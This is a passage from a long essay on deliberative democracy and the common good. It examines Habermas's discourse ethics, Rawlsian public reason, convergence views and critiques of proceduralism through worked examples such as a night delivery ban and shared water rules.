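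Moral discourse concerns what is equally in everyone's interest. Participants apply (U) by considering how the rule would affect each person. Residents above the loading bays would sleep better, night drivers would lose part of their pay, and a hospital might run short of supplies. Suppose the first draft also sends the lorries past a housing estate on the edge of the city, and the council never consulted the tenants there. They need sleep as much as anyone else, so the comfort of people in the centre gives them no reason to accept the draft. A version that spreads the traffic among several routes and exempts the hospital has a better chance of satisfying (U).

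For Habermas, no ethical value can outweigh a moral norm, so the city's wish for a quiet centre could not justify moving all the noise to the estate. Critics including Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam have argued that he cannot separate moral and ethical questions so sharply. To compare a delivery driver's lost wages with a resident's lost sleep, for example, the council has to judge how much each matters in a person's life, and people with different ideas of a good life may judge this differently.

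The reconstruction therefore entitles the drivers and the tenants to a hearing, and if (U) is sound, it also rules out defending the ban on the ground that some people's sleep matters less. But neither requirement determines whether the ban should begin at eleven or at midnight, or how much compensation the drivers should get. Habermas allows fair compromises in democratic lawmaking, and several versions of the ban could count as fair. He offers only a procedure for choosing among them, in which the council can negotiate, vote, and let the losers raise the matter again.

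It is also unclear whose agreement counts. The discourse principle covers everyone a norm might affect, but the principle of democracy covers only citizens. A driver from the next town may lose a third of his income because of a ban he cannot vote on. For his interests to count in the council, someone there has to speak for him.

### Private and public autonomy

The drivers' complaint concerns both their freedom to earn a living as they choose and their share in making the rules that limit it. Habermas calls the first private autonomy, which individual rights protect, and the second public autonomy, which citizens exercise by making law together. Liberals have often given priority to private autonomy, and radical democrats to public autonomy. In *Between Facts and Norms* (published in German in 1992), Habermas argued that the two are "co-original", meaning that neither has priority and each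 presupposes the other.

Public autonomy presupposes private autonomy because citizens make law together as legal persons who already hold rights. A tenant whose landlord can evict her for criticising his haulage firm has a vote but cannot safely say what she thinks. Private autonomy in turn presupposes public autonomy because somebody has to decide what the rights protect. A ban that treats all drivers alike may still be unfair to those who work at night because they look after children during the day. An essay in Boston Review quotes Habermas's view that the people affected must first discuss which features matter in "treating typical cases as alike or different".

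From (D) and the form of modern law, Habermas derives five kinds of basic rights: equal individual liberties, membership of the legal community, legal protection, political participation, and the living conditions people need to use the other four. He calls the first three "unsaturated placeholders" because citizens have to give them specific content. Joshua Cohen objected that nothing as rich as this scheme of liberties follows from applying (D) to the legal form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that by "legal form" Habermas means more than the rule of law; he means the whole role that law plays in modern societies that have lost their shared traditions. This makes the derivation more plausible, but much of the content then comes from modern constitutional states and not from the presuppositions of argument.

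The mutual dependence of rights and democracy also creates a circle, which the Boston Review essay illustrates with laws against racist speech. Some people think equal participation requires such laws, and others think it forbids them. On Habermas's view, only a properly democratic debate can settle the question. But we cannot tell whether a debate was properly democratic until we know whether it should have allowed racist speech.

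Habermas is aware of the circle and writes of a "spiraling self-application of law". He regards a constitution as a project that citizens keep correcting. A country might begin by letting only property owners vote, and its excluded citizens could later use the constitution's language of equality to challenge that rule. This explains how a flawed beginning can lead to improvement. It also means that the first debate must rely on some rights that no properly democratic debate has yet approved.

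### Taylor on the reason for arguing

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor reverses Habermas's order and gives the good priority over the right. He objects that a procedural ethics depends for its motivation on a substantive good that it does not state. A councillor who could push the ban through in a private deal may ask why she should bother to convince the drivers. We could tell her that people deserve reasons for the rules they live under, but that answer already assumes a view of what is good in how people treat one another.

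Habermas's starting point gives Taylor some support. Habermas assumes that people would rather talk than use violence or bargain, and that they remain determined to deliberate even after failing to find a shared good. He does not derive this determination from the rules of argument.

He concedes part of the objection. He writes that without the religious promise of salvation, people lose their strongest motive for obeying moral commands, and that someone who knows what is right may still do something else. He even speaks of a remnant of the good at the core of the right. But a defender can distinguish what moves people to argue from what makes their conclusions valid, just as a mathematician may work for love of elegance without using that love as a premise in her proofs.

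The distinction protects the rules that apply within an argument, but it does not help a council decide whether to have one, as it must whenever it chooses between a public hearing and a private deal. Taylor is right on this point. But the councillor needs only a modest good, and people who disagree about all-night markets could still agree that drivers deserve an explanation.

### Benhabib on equal respect

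Seyla Benhabib, who initially supported discourse ethics, argued in 1986 that (U) was redundant. She thought (D) was enough, provided that its defenders openly added two moral premises, "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity". Otherwise, they assume equal respect in the rules about who may speak, then present it as the conclusion that everyone's interests count equally.

Habermas replies that the presuppositions of argument are not moral. Inclusion means only that access to the discussion is unrestricted, and equal voice and sincerity are duties people have as participants in argument. Similarly, an auctioneer has to accept bids from anyone in the room, but that does not mean everyone there deserves an equal share of the goods.

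This answers the charge of circularity but makes the derivation harder. If the premises have no moral content, Habermas has to explain how a moral principle follows from them. The servants in the village had full access to the discussion, but that did not give their interests equal weight.

Habermas later added stronger premises, including a theory of how societies come to replace traditional norms with universal ones. Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. This is a problem for an argument meant to rely only on what people everywhere presuppose. Benhabib's approach is easier to defend because she states her assumptions openly. The drawback is that someone who denies equal respect no longer contradicts himself merely by arguing.

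### The exchange with Rawls

In 1995 *The Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's criticism of Rawls together with Rawls's "Reply to Habermas". Rawls's theory derives principles of justice from a choice that people would make without knowing their own place in society. Habermas objected that this leaves citizens too little to do, because they find the philosopher's results already in their constitution and cannot "reignite the radical democratic embers" of that original choice. He thought philosophers should clarify the procedure of public argument and leave substantive questions to the participants.

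Rawls's reply to Habermas, included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), has a section called "Procedural Versus Substantive Justice". According to *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure* (Gledhill, 2011), Rawls argued there that the justice of a procedure always depends partly on the justice of its outcomes. He objected that Habermas relies on substantive principles too, since Habermas expects public reasoning to have reasonable results only to the extent that it meets the conditions of ideal discourse. He added that if Habermas is concerned with legitimacy and not justice, his account is inadequate, because legitimate procedures can produce unjust laws, and procedures lose their legitimacy if the laws become too unjust.

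Habermas answered that Rawls had misunderstood his use of "procedural". He meant that when people argue under the right conditions, we have reason to assume that their results are rationally acceptable. Gledhill agrees that Rawls missed this sense, but thinks Rawls was right that the procedure is not purely formal, because it depends on the value of autonomy. He thinks Rawls and Habermas really disagree about whether this value has to regulate the procedure as a separate principle or is already implicit in it.

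We can test this by asking whose agreement makes a norm valid. If everyone affected actually had to agree, almost no norm would be valid, because they could never all meet. Christopher McMahon adds a second objection, which is Blum's problem of error again. If validity depended on a continuing joint judgement, anyone who departed from a norm would end its validity, so nobody could criticise him for breaking it.

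Habermas requires only that people *could* agree, and he lets participants speak for those who are absent, including people not yet born. But if two councillors may imagine what absent tenants would say, one councillor could do it alone. The Boston Review essay points out that possible agreement is a substantive test of a law, and an elite body's laws might meet it better than a democratic body's.

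Habermas replies that nobody can reliably judge what others could accept without hearing from them. Christiano's transport planner, who underestimated the need for a late bus, illustrates this. It is a strong reason for holding actual debates, but it makes their value partly epistemic, as in Estlund's theory. Habermas does add that agreement about a norm, unlike agreement about a fact, helps to make the norm valid. Even so, he holds that legitimate laws must not contradict basic moral principles, and a parliament that debated properly could still pass one that does. Rawls was right to the extent that Habermas has a standard for the content of laws, although Habermas leaves citizens to apply it.

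### From speaking to legislating

The rules of argument bind a councillor only while the council is debating. She has to let the night drivers speak, answer them honestly and refrain from threatening them. Suppose she does all this, finds no good reply to their complaint, and then votes for the ban because she lives above a loading bay. Most people would say she has wronged the drivers, but she broke no rule of argument. Habermas accepts that these rules have no "immediate practical effects" on what people do outside discourse.

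In his view, moral duties come from the norms that people test in discourse. If the councillor and the drivers agreed that no group should lose much of its income without compensation, and their norm satisfied (U), she would have a duty to follow it when she votes. But councils often vote because they have failed to agree. Without such an agreement, having to listen to the drivers does not show that she must give their interests equal weight. A judge, for example, has to hear a defendant out but need not give any weight to his wish to escape punishment.

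Deriving legislators' duties from the rules of argument therefore requires the further premise that legislators owe equal respect to the people their laws coerce. That premise is reasonable, and Benhabib states something close to it, but a councillor can deny it without breaking any rule of argument.

A more limited duty does not depend on this premise. Habermas thinks that anyone who claims something is true accepts an obligation to defend it against all future objections, and he treats claims that a norm is right as analogous. Councillors who tell the drivers that the ban is justified make such a claim, and keep making it as long as they defend the ban. If the drivers return a year later with measurements showing that residents sleep no better, the councillors cannot refuse to consider this evidence and still maintain that the ban is justified. They could escape this duty only by enforcing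 the ban without claiming that it is right, as the mayor did with her decree.

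## Can reasons that everyone could accept settle the common good?

Habermas could not show that the rules of argument oblige legislators to give everyone's interests equal weight. Rawls does not try to derive this kind of equality, but starts from two ideas he finds in the public culture of constitutional democracies: that citizens are free and equal, and that society is a fair system of cooperation among them. He then asks what reasons people who accept these ideas may give one another for the laws that bind them all. If such reasons always supported a single answer, citizens of different religions and outlooks could use them to work out what their common good requires.

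### What public reason governs

Rawls limits public reason to constitutional essentials (such as who may vote and which basic rights people have) and matters of basic justice (such as the distribution of income and wealth). According to *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, public reason applies to judges, legislators and other officials, and to candidates for office and their campaign managers, but not to churches, universities or newspapers. Rawls says ordinary citizens should ask themselves which laws they would support as legislators, and for what reasons. He calls this part of a duty of civility, which is moral rather than legal because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

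Rawls's test for reasons is the criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms of cooperation to believe that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept those terms without being dominated or manipulated. Understanding the reasons isn't enough. Rawls remarks that Michael Servetus, a sixteenth-century theologian, could understand why the reformer John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. But Calvin could not expect Servetus to accept that reason as an equal citizen. Rawls doubts that any reason could pass this test and also justify slavery, a property qualification for voting, or denying women the vote.

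On many other questions, both sides can give reasons that everyone could accept. In 1784 and 1785 Patrick Henry and James Madison debated whether Virginia should have an established church. Henry argued that Christian teaching would restrain vice and keep the peace. Madison answered that an orderly society did not need one, and he knew that colonies without an established church, notably Pennsylvania, had prospered. Rawls observes that they argued almost entirely from political values.

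Rawls therefore expects citizens who follow public reason to disagree. They may hold any of a family of liberal conceptions of justice. Each lists basic rights, gives them priority over claims about the general good, and ensures that everyone has adequate means to use them. Even Catholic views of the common good belong to the family if their adherents express them in terms of political values. When citizens disagree, they vote. If they and their officials have sincerely followed public reason, the result is legitimate law, though Rawls adds that this doesn't make it "true or correct". A Catholic who loses a vote on abortion can accept that the law binds her and continue to argue against it.

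### The interests of equal citizens

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls identified the common good more directly, through a "principle of common interest" by which we judge institutions from the position of someone who has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities as everyone else. Suppose a city must decide whether to disinfect its water supply. Residents can see that cholera threatens them all without knowing whether they are rich or poor. Rawls's own examples, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are reasonable rules for public order, efficient measures for public health and safety, and national defence in a just war.

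He confined the principle to matters in which distributive effects are "immaterial or irrelevant". That is a serious restriction, because the city also has to pay for the disinfection. A flat charge would fall hardest on the poor and an income tax on the rich, and everyone's need for clean water isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

In *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* (2020), the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman gives a fuller list of shared interests. He bases the common good on citizens' "civil interests" in security, equal basic liberties, diverse opportunities and an adequate social minimum. He takes the term from John Locke, who confined government to protecting interests such as life, liberty, health and property. For Freeman, public reasons are those that these interests support. Reasons can be shared without being public. For example, everyone has reason to wash their clothes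 now and then, but this is not a political value.

Freeman identifies civil interests by asking what people need to cooperate as equals and pursue their own ideas of a good life. A philosopher can answer that question before anyone votes, so Freeman's account of the common good is at least partly substantive. Citizens still decide how much weight each interest deserves and which laws would serve it.

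### Cohen's argument from equal citizenship

In *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*, Cohen (1996) starts from deliberation and reaches a substantive view of the common good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, citizens must offer one another reasons they can properly expect others to accept despite their different outlooks. "This law would make me richer" is not such a reason, so a proposal has to respond to everyone's interests. Because citizens also recognise one another as equal members of the community, they can reject any claim that some people's interests count for less. Laws must therefore fit a public understanding of the common good that treats people as equals.

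This argument avoids the problem of the village in which servants and masters agree that the masters' comfort matters more. Cohen's citizens cannot accept that agreement, because they recognise one another as equals and so have already rejected the reason for it. The argument therefore shows what follows from accepting equality, but gives no reason to accept it.

Cohen gives Rawls's difference principle as one example of a suitable understanding of the common good. He had also done so in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), which discusses Stuart Hampshire's criticism of Rawls. Suppose a society has three equal groups and can choose among four economic plans. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of pounds.

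| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan 1 | 26 | 30 | 36 |
| Plan 2 | 23 | 38 | 40 |
| Plan 3 | 22 | 28 | 55 |

Everyone does better under any of the numbered plans than under equal shares. Plan 1 satisfies the difference principle because the poorest group does best under it. Cohen gives two reasons for thinking that this principle expresses the equality of citizens. First, the principle starts from equal shares, since the state has no reason to favour anyone for their class or talents. Second, it ensures, roughly, that nobody is worse off than anyone needs to be. Under plans 2 and 3, some people have less than 26, although the society could have prevented this.

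But someone could defend plan 3 without treating anyone's interests as less important. It gives the highest average income, 35, and everyone's income counts equally towards an average. A poor citizen can object that a high average does not help her pay her rent, while a rich citizen can object that choosing plan 1 over plan 3 costs him 19 and gives her only 4. Equal citizenship rules out choosing plan 3 on the grounds that the rich matter more, but it is less clear that it rules out choosing the plan for its high average.

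Cohen can accept this, since he calls the difference principle only a "natural expression" of his ideal. Rawls's family of liberal conceptions is similarly permissive, because it requires adequate means for everyone but not the greatest possible income for the poorest. Cohen's argument therefore works best for excluding views of the common good that rank some citizens below others. Several views remain, and they would support different plans.

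### Does solidarity ask for more?

Defenders of a communal conception could object that citizens owe one another more than fair shares. Plan 1 favours the poorest group, so citizens who cooperate under it do not all work for one another's interests in the same way. But when citizens maintain a court system or a clean water supply because everyone needs it, each works for the others as they work for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mutuality, and suggests it may explain why Rawls wanted citizens to appeal to common interests wherever possible.

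National defence is a clearer case. Suppose a country leaves its defence to private agencies that hire mercenaries and sell protection. The mercenaries come mostly from the poorest group, and they earn so much that no other arrangement would give that group a higher income. If only income counted, the difference principle would favour this arrangement. Many people would still object that the rich have bought their way out of a danger that citizens should face together.

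Cohen can reply that equal citizens could offer one another this objection as a reason, so deliberation can take solidarity into account. That is true, but some citizens will reasonably deny that they owe strangers anything beyond a fair contribution, so a demand for solidarity may fail the test of acceptability. Communal theorists have to say either that such citizens misunderstand what citizenship involves, or that the common good can require something that not all reasonable citizens accept.

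Appeals to unity should also not hide unequal burdens. A miner may wonder why he should forget his interests as a miner when the nation needs coal. The political philosopher Michael Walzer answers that the community should treat miners like conscripts and pay for safety research, health care, early retirement and decent pensions. Citizens who pay for these things show solidarity by attending to one group's needs, so a communal conception of the common good can't set aside every sectional interest.

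### Must everyone have the same reason?

A law could be acceptable to everyone even if they accept it for different reasons. One resident supports the proposal to close the town's library on Sundays because her scripture forbids Sunday work, and another because he thinks workers should have the same day off. Neither gives any weight to the other's reason.

On a *consensus* view, the law needs support from reasons that all reasonable citizens could recognise as valid. Habermas goes further and requires the same reasons to convince everyone. On Rawls's weaker version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one citizen may support a law because it promotes equal opportunity and another because it protects religious freedom, as long as everyone accepts both values as relevant. On a *convergence* view, which the American philosopher Gerald Gaus defended, a rule can be justified if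 each person has a sufficient reason of her own to accept it. The scriptural reason can then help to justify closing the library, although it doesn't justify the closure to people who don't share that faith.

Gaus applied this test to all of social morality, not only to fundamental political questions. He thought that when we demand that people follow a rule, we must believe they have sufficient reason to comply. What gives a person sufficient reason depends partly on her other justified beliefs, so he saw no ground for requiring everyone to have the same reason.

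Rawls rejected justification that proceeds group by group "until all are covered", because he wanted a basis that citizens could share. A shared basis also helps people apply a rule to new cases. Suppose some citizens support closing the library on Sundays for scriptural reasons, and others support it out of concern for paid workers. If volunteers offer to open the library, the scriptural reason counts against letting them, while the concern for paid workers does not. If the rule is unclear about volunteers, a judge would find no common purpose to guide her.

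The philosopher Jonathan Quong further objects that the believer must sincerely think her neighbour is justified in supporting the law for a reason she rejects. She must therefore accept that justification can vary from person to person, which reasonable people can dispute. Supporters of convergence can answer that we accept this variation in ordinary life. A detective who has seen the fingerprints may be justified in suspecting the butler, while a guest who has not seen them is justified in trusting him. It is more controversial to say the same of people who disagree about religion or values than of people who have seen different evidence.

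### Three citizens, three rules

A small example shows how much convergence settles. Three neighbours draw water from the same shrinking underground source. They consider three rules. Rule A allows each household the same amount of water, rule B allows each person the same amount, and rule C sells pumping rights to the highest bidder. If they adopt no rule, everyone can pump as much as they like.

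| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | B |
| Second choice | B | A | A |
| Third choice | No rule | No rule | C |
| Fourth choice | C | C | No rule |

To apply the convergence test, we compare each rule with having no rule. All three neighbours prefer both A and B to no rule, so both pass. C fails because Ana and Ben would rather have no rule than an auction. Gaus calls the remaining rules, A and B, the eligible set. Ben and Carla prefer B to A, but A is still eligible because they have reason to follow it rather than have no rule.

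Something other than justification must therefore determine which rule the neighbours follow. They could vote, and B would win by two to one. Gaus thought that stable rules usually emerge through social evolution, with the outcome depending on where the process starts. If the first families in the area happened to share water by household, rule A may have become the custom, and each neighbour would have sufficient reason to keep to it.

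A proceduralist might welcome this result, because a procedure or a history determines which rule the neighbours have, though only among the eligible rules. Even a fair vote for the auction would not justify it to Ana or Ben. This limit differs from Blum's substantive standards because it depends on how the neighbours rank the rules, so different neighbours could have a different eligible set.

Now suppose a fourth neighbour, Dov, has the deepest well and would rather have no rule than any of those proposed. A and B both fail, so the eligible set is empty. His objection leaves Ana, Ben and Carla with no rule, which all three think is worse than either A or B. A city of a million people would very likely include someone like Dov.

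Gaus can reply that the test depends on what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, rather than on what they believe now. If Dov has overlooked that his well will soon run dry, better reasoning would lead him to accept a rule. But it may not change his mind if he plans to sell his house before the water runs out.

A consensus theorist can deal with Dov more easily. "I'll have moved away by then" is not a reason he could expect his neighbours to accept, so it cannot block a rule. This seems right, but the theorist reaches it by judging Dov's reasons by a standard of equal concern.

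We can also question why having no rule should be the default. Unlimited pumping affects Ana as much as a quota affects Dov. If it also had to be acceptable to everyone, it would fail, because three of the four reject it. The test favours Dov because it requires a justification for rules but not for their absence. Critics of theories on which only coercion requires public justification worry about a similar presumption, since it could prevent a state from doing many things that most people think it may do.

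### Does "reasonable" contain the conclusion?

Every version of public reason sets aside some people's objections. A law against murder can be justified even if someone who wants to commit murder rejects it. Rawls requires a law to be acceptable only to reasonable citizens, who propose fair terms to one another, keep to them if others do, and accept that people reasoning in good faith will differ about religion and philosophy. A racist who rejects equal rights is not reasonable in this sense. But if we count only people who accept equality, we should expect them to agree on laws that treat people as equals.

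Estlund used an absurd example to show why such agreement proves little. Suppose a principle states that moral principles are valid only if Albert endorses them, and Albert endorses this one. The principle passes its own test, but that gives us no reason to think Albert has any authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such principles "insular". A defender of public reason has to explain why reasonable citizens are the right people to consult when Albert is not, and can't do so by pointing out that they endorse public reason. Estlund concluded that political philosophy must claim that at least one principle is true, not just acceptable to the people it selects.

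The philosopher David Enoch raises a related dilemma. If we take people nearly as they are, some of them will reject laws against racial or sexual discrimination, and those laws will fail the test. If we imagine people who are much better informed and better disposed, it is unclear how their acceptance justifies a law to anyone who actually lives under it. It might be simpler to call the law right and its opponents mistaken. Blum made a similar objection to defining the common good by the choices of fully informed citizens.

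Quong's reply avoids part of this dilemma by basing public reason on justice rather than consent. On his view, we begin with the ideal of society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens, and we justify laws by reasons drawn from that ideal because fairness requires it. Imagined agreement then isn't meant to stand in for actual agreement. The racist's refusal doesn't make a ban on discrimination unjust, and calling him unreasonable need not deprive him of any rights.

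This is a good reply to Enoch, but it makes public reason less ambitious, because the ideal of free and equal citizens becomes a premise that needs some other defense. People who accept that ideal can still learn from reasoning together, since accepting it does not settle in advance whether peace in Virginia required an established church. But they cannot claim to have arrived at their commitment to equality by asking what everyone could accept.

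### When public reasons run out

Rawls thought that political values alone should give a reasonable answer to all, or nearly all, fundamental questions, a requirement he called completeness. Critics doubt that political values alone can settle issues such as abortion, the treatment of animals, and what we owe to future generations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways public reason can fall short. It is *inconclusive* if it supports several answers and does not show which is best, and *indeterminate* if it supports none. Public reason might be inconclusive about a choice between two adequate pension schemes. It could be indeterminate about whether a city may permit painful experiments on mice, because the answer seems to depend on how much an animal's pain matters, and the shared interests of citizens have little bearing on that.

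Most defenders of public reason accept that it is often inconclusive and deny that this is a fault. Its purpose is to ensure that laws are justifiable to everyone, and several competing laws can meet that standard. Citizens can then choose among them by vote, as long as that method is itself justifiable. Rawls compares citizens in this position to judges facing evenly balanced legal arguments. Just as those judges may not decide by their personal politics, citizens may not simply fall back on their religion or philosophy. They must vote for the ordering of political values that they sincerely think most reasonable.

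However, a citizen's religion may affect which ordering of political values she thinks most reasonable. In a vote on abortion, two people could appeal to the same values, such as respect for human life and the equality of women, but rank them differently because one believes that a fetus has a soul. Rawls said that religious and philosophical doctrines must not manipulate political values "from behind the scenes", but his only test for such distortion is whether the resulting order is unreasonable. If both orderings pass, the voters' disagreement about the soul may still decide the outcome, although neither mentions it.

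For indeterminate questions, some defenders suggest postponing the decision, finding a compromise or drawing lots. These methods treat citizens fairly but may treat the mice badly. If animal pain matters a great deal, a lottery gives the experiments a chance of going ahead when they should have none. Postponement is not neutral either, because the current law stays in force while citizens wait. These methods give a society a fair way to live with its disagreement, but they do not show whether its decision was good.

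### Do religious citizens bear a heavier burden?

A believer who thinks a law is right because God commands it must find another reason to justify it publicly, while her secular neighbour can often give his real reason. Critics conclude that public reason is unfair to religious citizens.

Rawls replies that public reason excludes secular philosophies of life as well. A utilitarian may not rest a constitutional argument on the claim that happiness is the only ultimate good, and a secular argument that homosexual relations are degrading is excluded just as a religious one is. He also lets people introduce their religious convictions into political debate at any time, on the condition, which he calls "the proviso", that they offer sufficient political reasons in due course. Someone could propose shelter for homeless people by telling the parable of the Good Samaritan, if she or others later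 explained how shelter serves values such as equal opportunity. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had satisfied the proviso because their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

Critics also ask why disagreement about the good life rules out a reason when disagreement about justice does not. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice usually share some premises, such as the value of fairness, and dispute what follows from them, whereas people who disagree about religion often share no such premises. This is plausible for two liberals arguing about taxes but less convincing for a libertarian and a socialist, who may disagree about what fairness is.

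Freeman concedes that liberal laws cannot have equal effects on every way of life. Liberal freedoms often lead people to question their faith, though he notes that they also unsettle secular traditions. He thinks laws can still be neutral in their justification if they impartially serve interests that all citizens share. He tests the argument that a majority should decide whether public schools have prayer by imagining an atheist majority. Few people who would let a religious majority introduce prayer would let an atheist majority introduce lessons in atheism. Where a law with a legitimate aim falls unusually hard on one group, he thinks fairness may call for an exemption. A dress code that bans all headgear applies to everyone equally but burdens people whose religion requires them to cover their heads.

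Freeman's test shows why a majority's faith cannot justify a law by itself, but a believer must still find reasons other than those that persuade her. Cristina Lafont offers a way to reduce this burden in *The Priority of Public Reasons and Religious Forms of Life*. She gives up Rawls's claim that public reasons must be sufficient to decide fundamental questions. In her view, they need only take priority over other reasons, by ruling out policies incompatible with the equal protection of everyone's basic rights.

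Lafont's argument begins with constitutional review. Some critics of public reason say that citizens may vote on whatever grounds they like, since the ballot is secret, as long as they respect the constitution. She points out that this condition already gives some reasons priority. When a court or other reviewing body finds that a popular law violates basic rights, it does not weigh the violation against the religious or economic benefits voters hoped for. Anyone who supports constitutional review must therefore be able to distinguish reasons for thinking a policy good from reasons for thinking it compatible with equal rights, and must let the second kind limit which policies are allowed.

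On this view, the woman who tells the parable of the Good Samaritan can use it as her reason for thinking that shelter is good, and she does not need a secular substitute. But if someone objects that the plan turns away homeless people of other faiths, she has to answer in terms of equal rights, as would a secular supporter. Lafont thus imposes the same duties on everyone, although they could still be harder to meet for people whose religion conflicts with equal rights.

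Her proposal also changes what public reasons contribute to the common good. They can show that a shelter must admit people of every faith, but not whether the town should spend its money on a shelter or a school. Residents will make that choice based on their own views of what is good, and may vote for the shelter without agreeing on why it is worth having.

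## Do democratic procedures presuppose substantive goods?

Residents who vote for a shelter for different reasons still have to agree to settle the matter by voting. Many theorists think this agreement is much easier to reach than agreement about what is good. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Innocence and Experience* (1989), and in a later review of Rawls, that people with conflicting moralities will always dispute whether an outcome is just but can all recognise that a process was fair. They agree that murder, enslavement, starvation and torture are great evils, and they need fair ways of settling disputes to avoid these evils. Cohen summarises Hampshire's view as saying that people can reasonably insist on being heard, but that it is fanatical to insist on winning.

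Robert Dahl thought agreement could extend a little further, to the principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and to some rights, such as the right to a fair trial. But he doubted that people could agree on a conception of the common good, because any such conception would be either too narrow for everyone to accept or too general to be much help.

Neither man claimed that a fair vote makes its result good. But a proceduralist who promises to do without a list of goods needs something like their view, because if citizens had to agree on goods before they could agree on a procedure, they would need at least a short list before they voted.

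### Ely's theory and Tribe's reply

American constitutional lawyers had a version of this argument in 1980. The US Constitution contains open-ended phrases, such as "the equal protection of the laws", and unelected judges have to decide what they require. In *Democracy and Distrust*, John Hart Ely proposed that judges use these phrases to keep the democratic process open and fair, and leave other choices about values to elected legislatures. On this view, a judge may strike down a law that stops a minority from voting, but not a law on working hours just because she thinks it unwise.

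Dorf (2005), in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust*, finds little in the Constitution to support Ely's claim that its central value is democratic participation. Ely based this claim on the observation that most of the text concerns offices, powers and elections. Dorf imagines a constitution that sets out such rules at great length and ends by declaring that its fundamental principle is respect for human dignity. We could not learn what this constitution was for by counting the words on each subject. Dorf thinks Ely's theory has lasted because its readers already believe that democracy is good, which Ely assumed without argument.

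Laurence Tribe made a broader objection in "The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories" (1980). He argued that anyone who chooses and defends a process has already taken a stand on values. Ely's wish to protect minorities from prejudice is an example. Burglars are a minority and lose every vote on the law of burglary, but we don't conclude that the process has failed them, because we think burglary is wrong. A judge who wants to tell prejudice from justified disapproval has to make a similar judgement, and she can't make it by looking only at how the legislature voted.

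This shows that Ely's judges need values, but it doesn't show which values they need or whether people who agree on a process could also agree on those values. Cohen addressed that problem in "Pluralism and Proceduralism".

### What a fair vote needs

Cohen calls a value procedural if we use it to judge procedures without regard to their results. Equal influence is a procedural value if we want it for its own sake, but not if we want it because it leads to fairer taxes.

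Some rights are part of democratic procedure. An election requires a right to vote, and it means little if the government bans opposition meetings. Cohen accepts that these rights are procedural. But he points out that they already go beyond a minimal definition of democracy as regular elections, competing parties and votes for all adults, because they also require the process to be open.

Fairness is one reason for wanting an open process. A law that forbids criticism of the army applies to everyone, but it effectively disenfranchises the army's critics. A resident who cannot read the council's plans, or who works two jobs and misses every meeting, also has a vote but little influence. Cohen argues that if fairness requires openness, it also requires some fair chance of influence. That could mean public education, a minimum income, or limits on campaign spending.

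Another reason for openness is that it improves decisions. This leads to a similar conclusion, because good public debate needs educated citizens. In 1993 the highest court of Massachusetts held that the state must educate all its children, rich and poor. A fundamental reason, the court said, was that they would have to take part as free citizens.

A proceduralist can accept all this and say that schools and incomes matter here only as means to a fair vote. The theory was supposed to need no substantive goods and now relies on a fairly long list of them, but they all serve the procedure. Cohen's next example concerns a good that does not serve the procedure.

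### The Sunday-worship amendment

Imagine a country with several religions, whose citizens have all agreed to settle their disagreements democratically. Everyone has and supports the rights that a democratic process requires, but the citizens have not agreed on freedom of religion. A majority passes a constitutional amendment that requires Sunday worship. Members of other religions can still vote, speak and stand for office, so they can campaign to repeal it.

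Nothing has gone wrong with the procedure. The minority might answer that a fair procedure is one that produces fair results, so this one was unfair. But then the citizens never agreed on what a fair procedure was, and Cohen has stipulated that they did.

Cohen asks whether people are really more likely to agree on a process that permits the amendment than on one that rules it out, which is a narrower question than why the amendment is wrong. A family whose faith requires worship on Saturday sees this as an obligation, not a preference. They might accept in advance that they could lose a vote on taxes, but it is hard to see how they could consent to a process through which a majority might realistically regulate their worship. A guarantee of religious freedom lowers the stakes and so makes the rest of the constitution easier to accept.

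Courts could enforce the guarantee, but Cohen is not arguing for courts in particular. The constitution might instead require a very large majority, or the approval of every religious group, for any law that affects worship. A proceduralist may say the example shows only which *form* of democracy is fair in a religiously divided country. Cohen replies that this "gives away the game". If broad approval is fairer because it protects worship, people are judging the procedure by its results. They need not agree about religion, but they must agree that people have an important interest in fulfilling their religious obligations. A proceduralist might say instead that broad approval is no fairer, just more stable. Cohen thinks even this is enough for his argument, because agreement on the procedure would still depend on protecting something other than the procedure.

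This is Cohen's strongest argument. Each guarantee in a constitution adds something to dispute, but it can also win supporters, because people are more willing to accept a constitution that protects them. The difficulty is that a guarantee can also lose supporters. A believer who thinks God wants the state to enforce Sunday worship may be unable to consent to a constitution that forbids such enforcement. Cohen could answer that fulfilling one's own religious duties is a weightier interest than making other people fulfil theirs, which most people would accept but this believer would not.

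### Reasons for a hearing

Hampshire himself thought that some practices were unjust in every society, including slavery, absolute monarchy, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women, and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes. He seems to have believed that no fair process could approve them once people realised that they were not natural and unchangeable. Cohen objects that if simple majority rule is fair, a majority could approve any of these practices if it wanted to. Hampshire must therefore have had in mind a process in which people give reasons, and in which nobody could adequately justify the burdens these practices impose. If that process is also democratic, it admits everyone as an equal, so Cohen's argument from equal citizenship applies and excludes reasons that rank some citizens below others.

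However, people can accept equal votes as a truce. After a civil war, a party may agree to elections only because it cannot win by force, and still believe its opponents are inferior. Cohen suggests that democratic politics may gradually change such beliefs. He cites Dahl's observation that belief in human equality has tended to grow in stable democracies, and offers the history of socialist parties as an example of how this can happen. These parties began the twentieth century representing the industrial working class, which they expected to become a majority. When it did not, they had to win votes elsewhere, so they started to address all citizens as equals. But politicians have also won elections by turning a majority against a minority.

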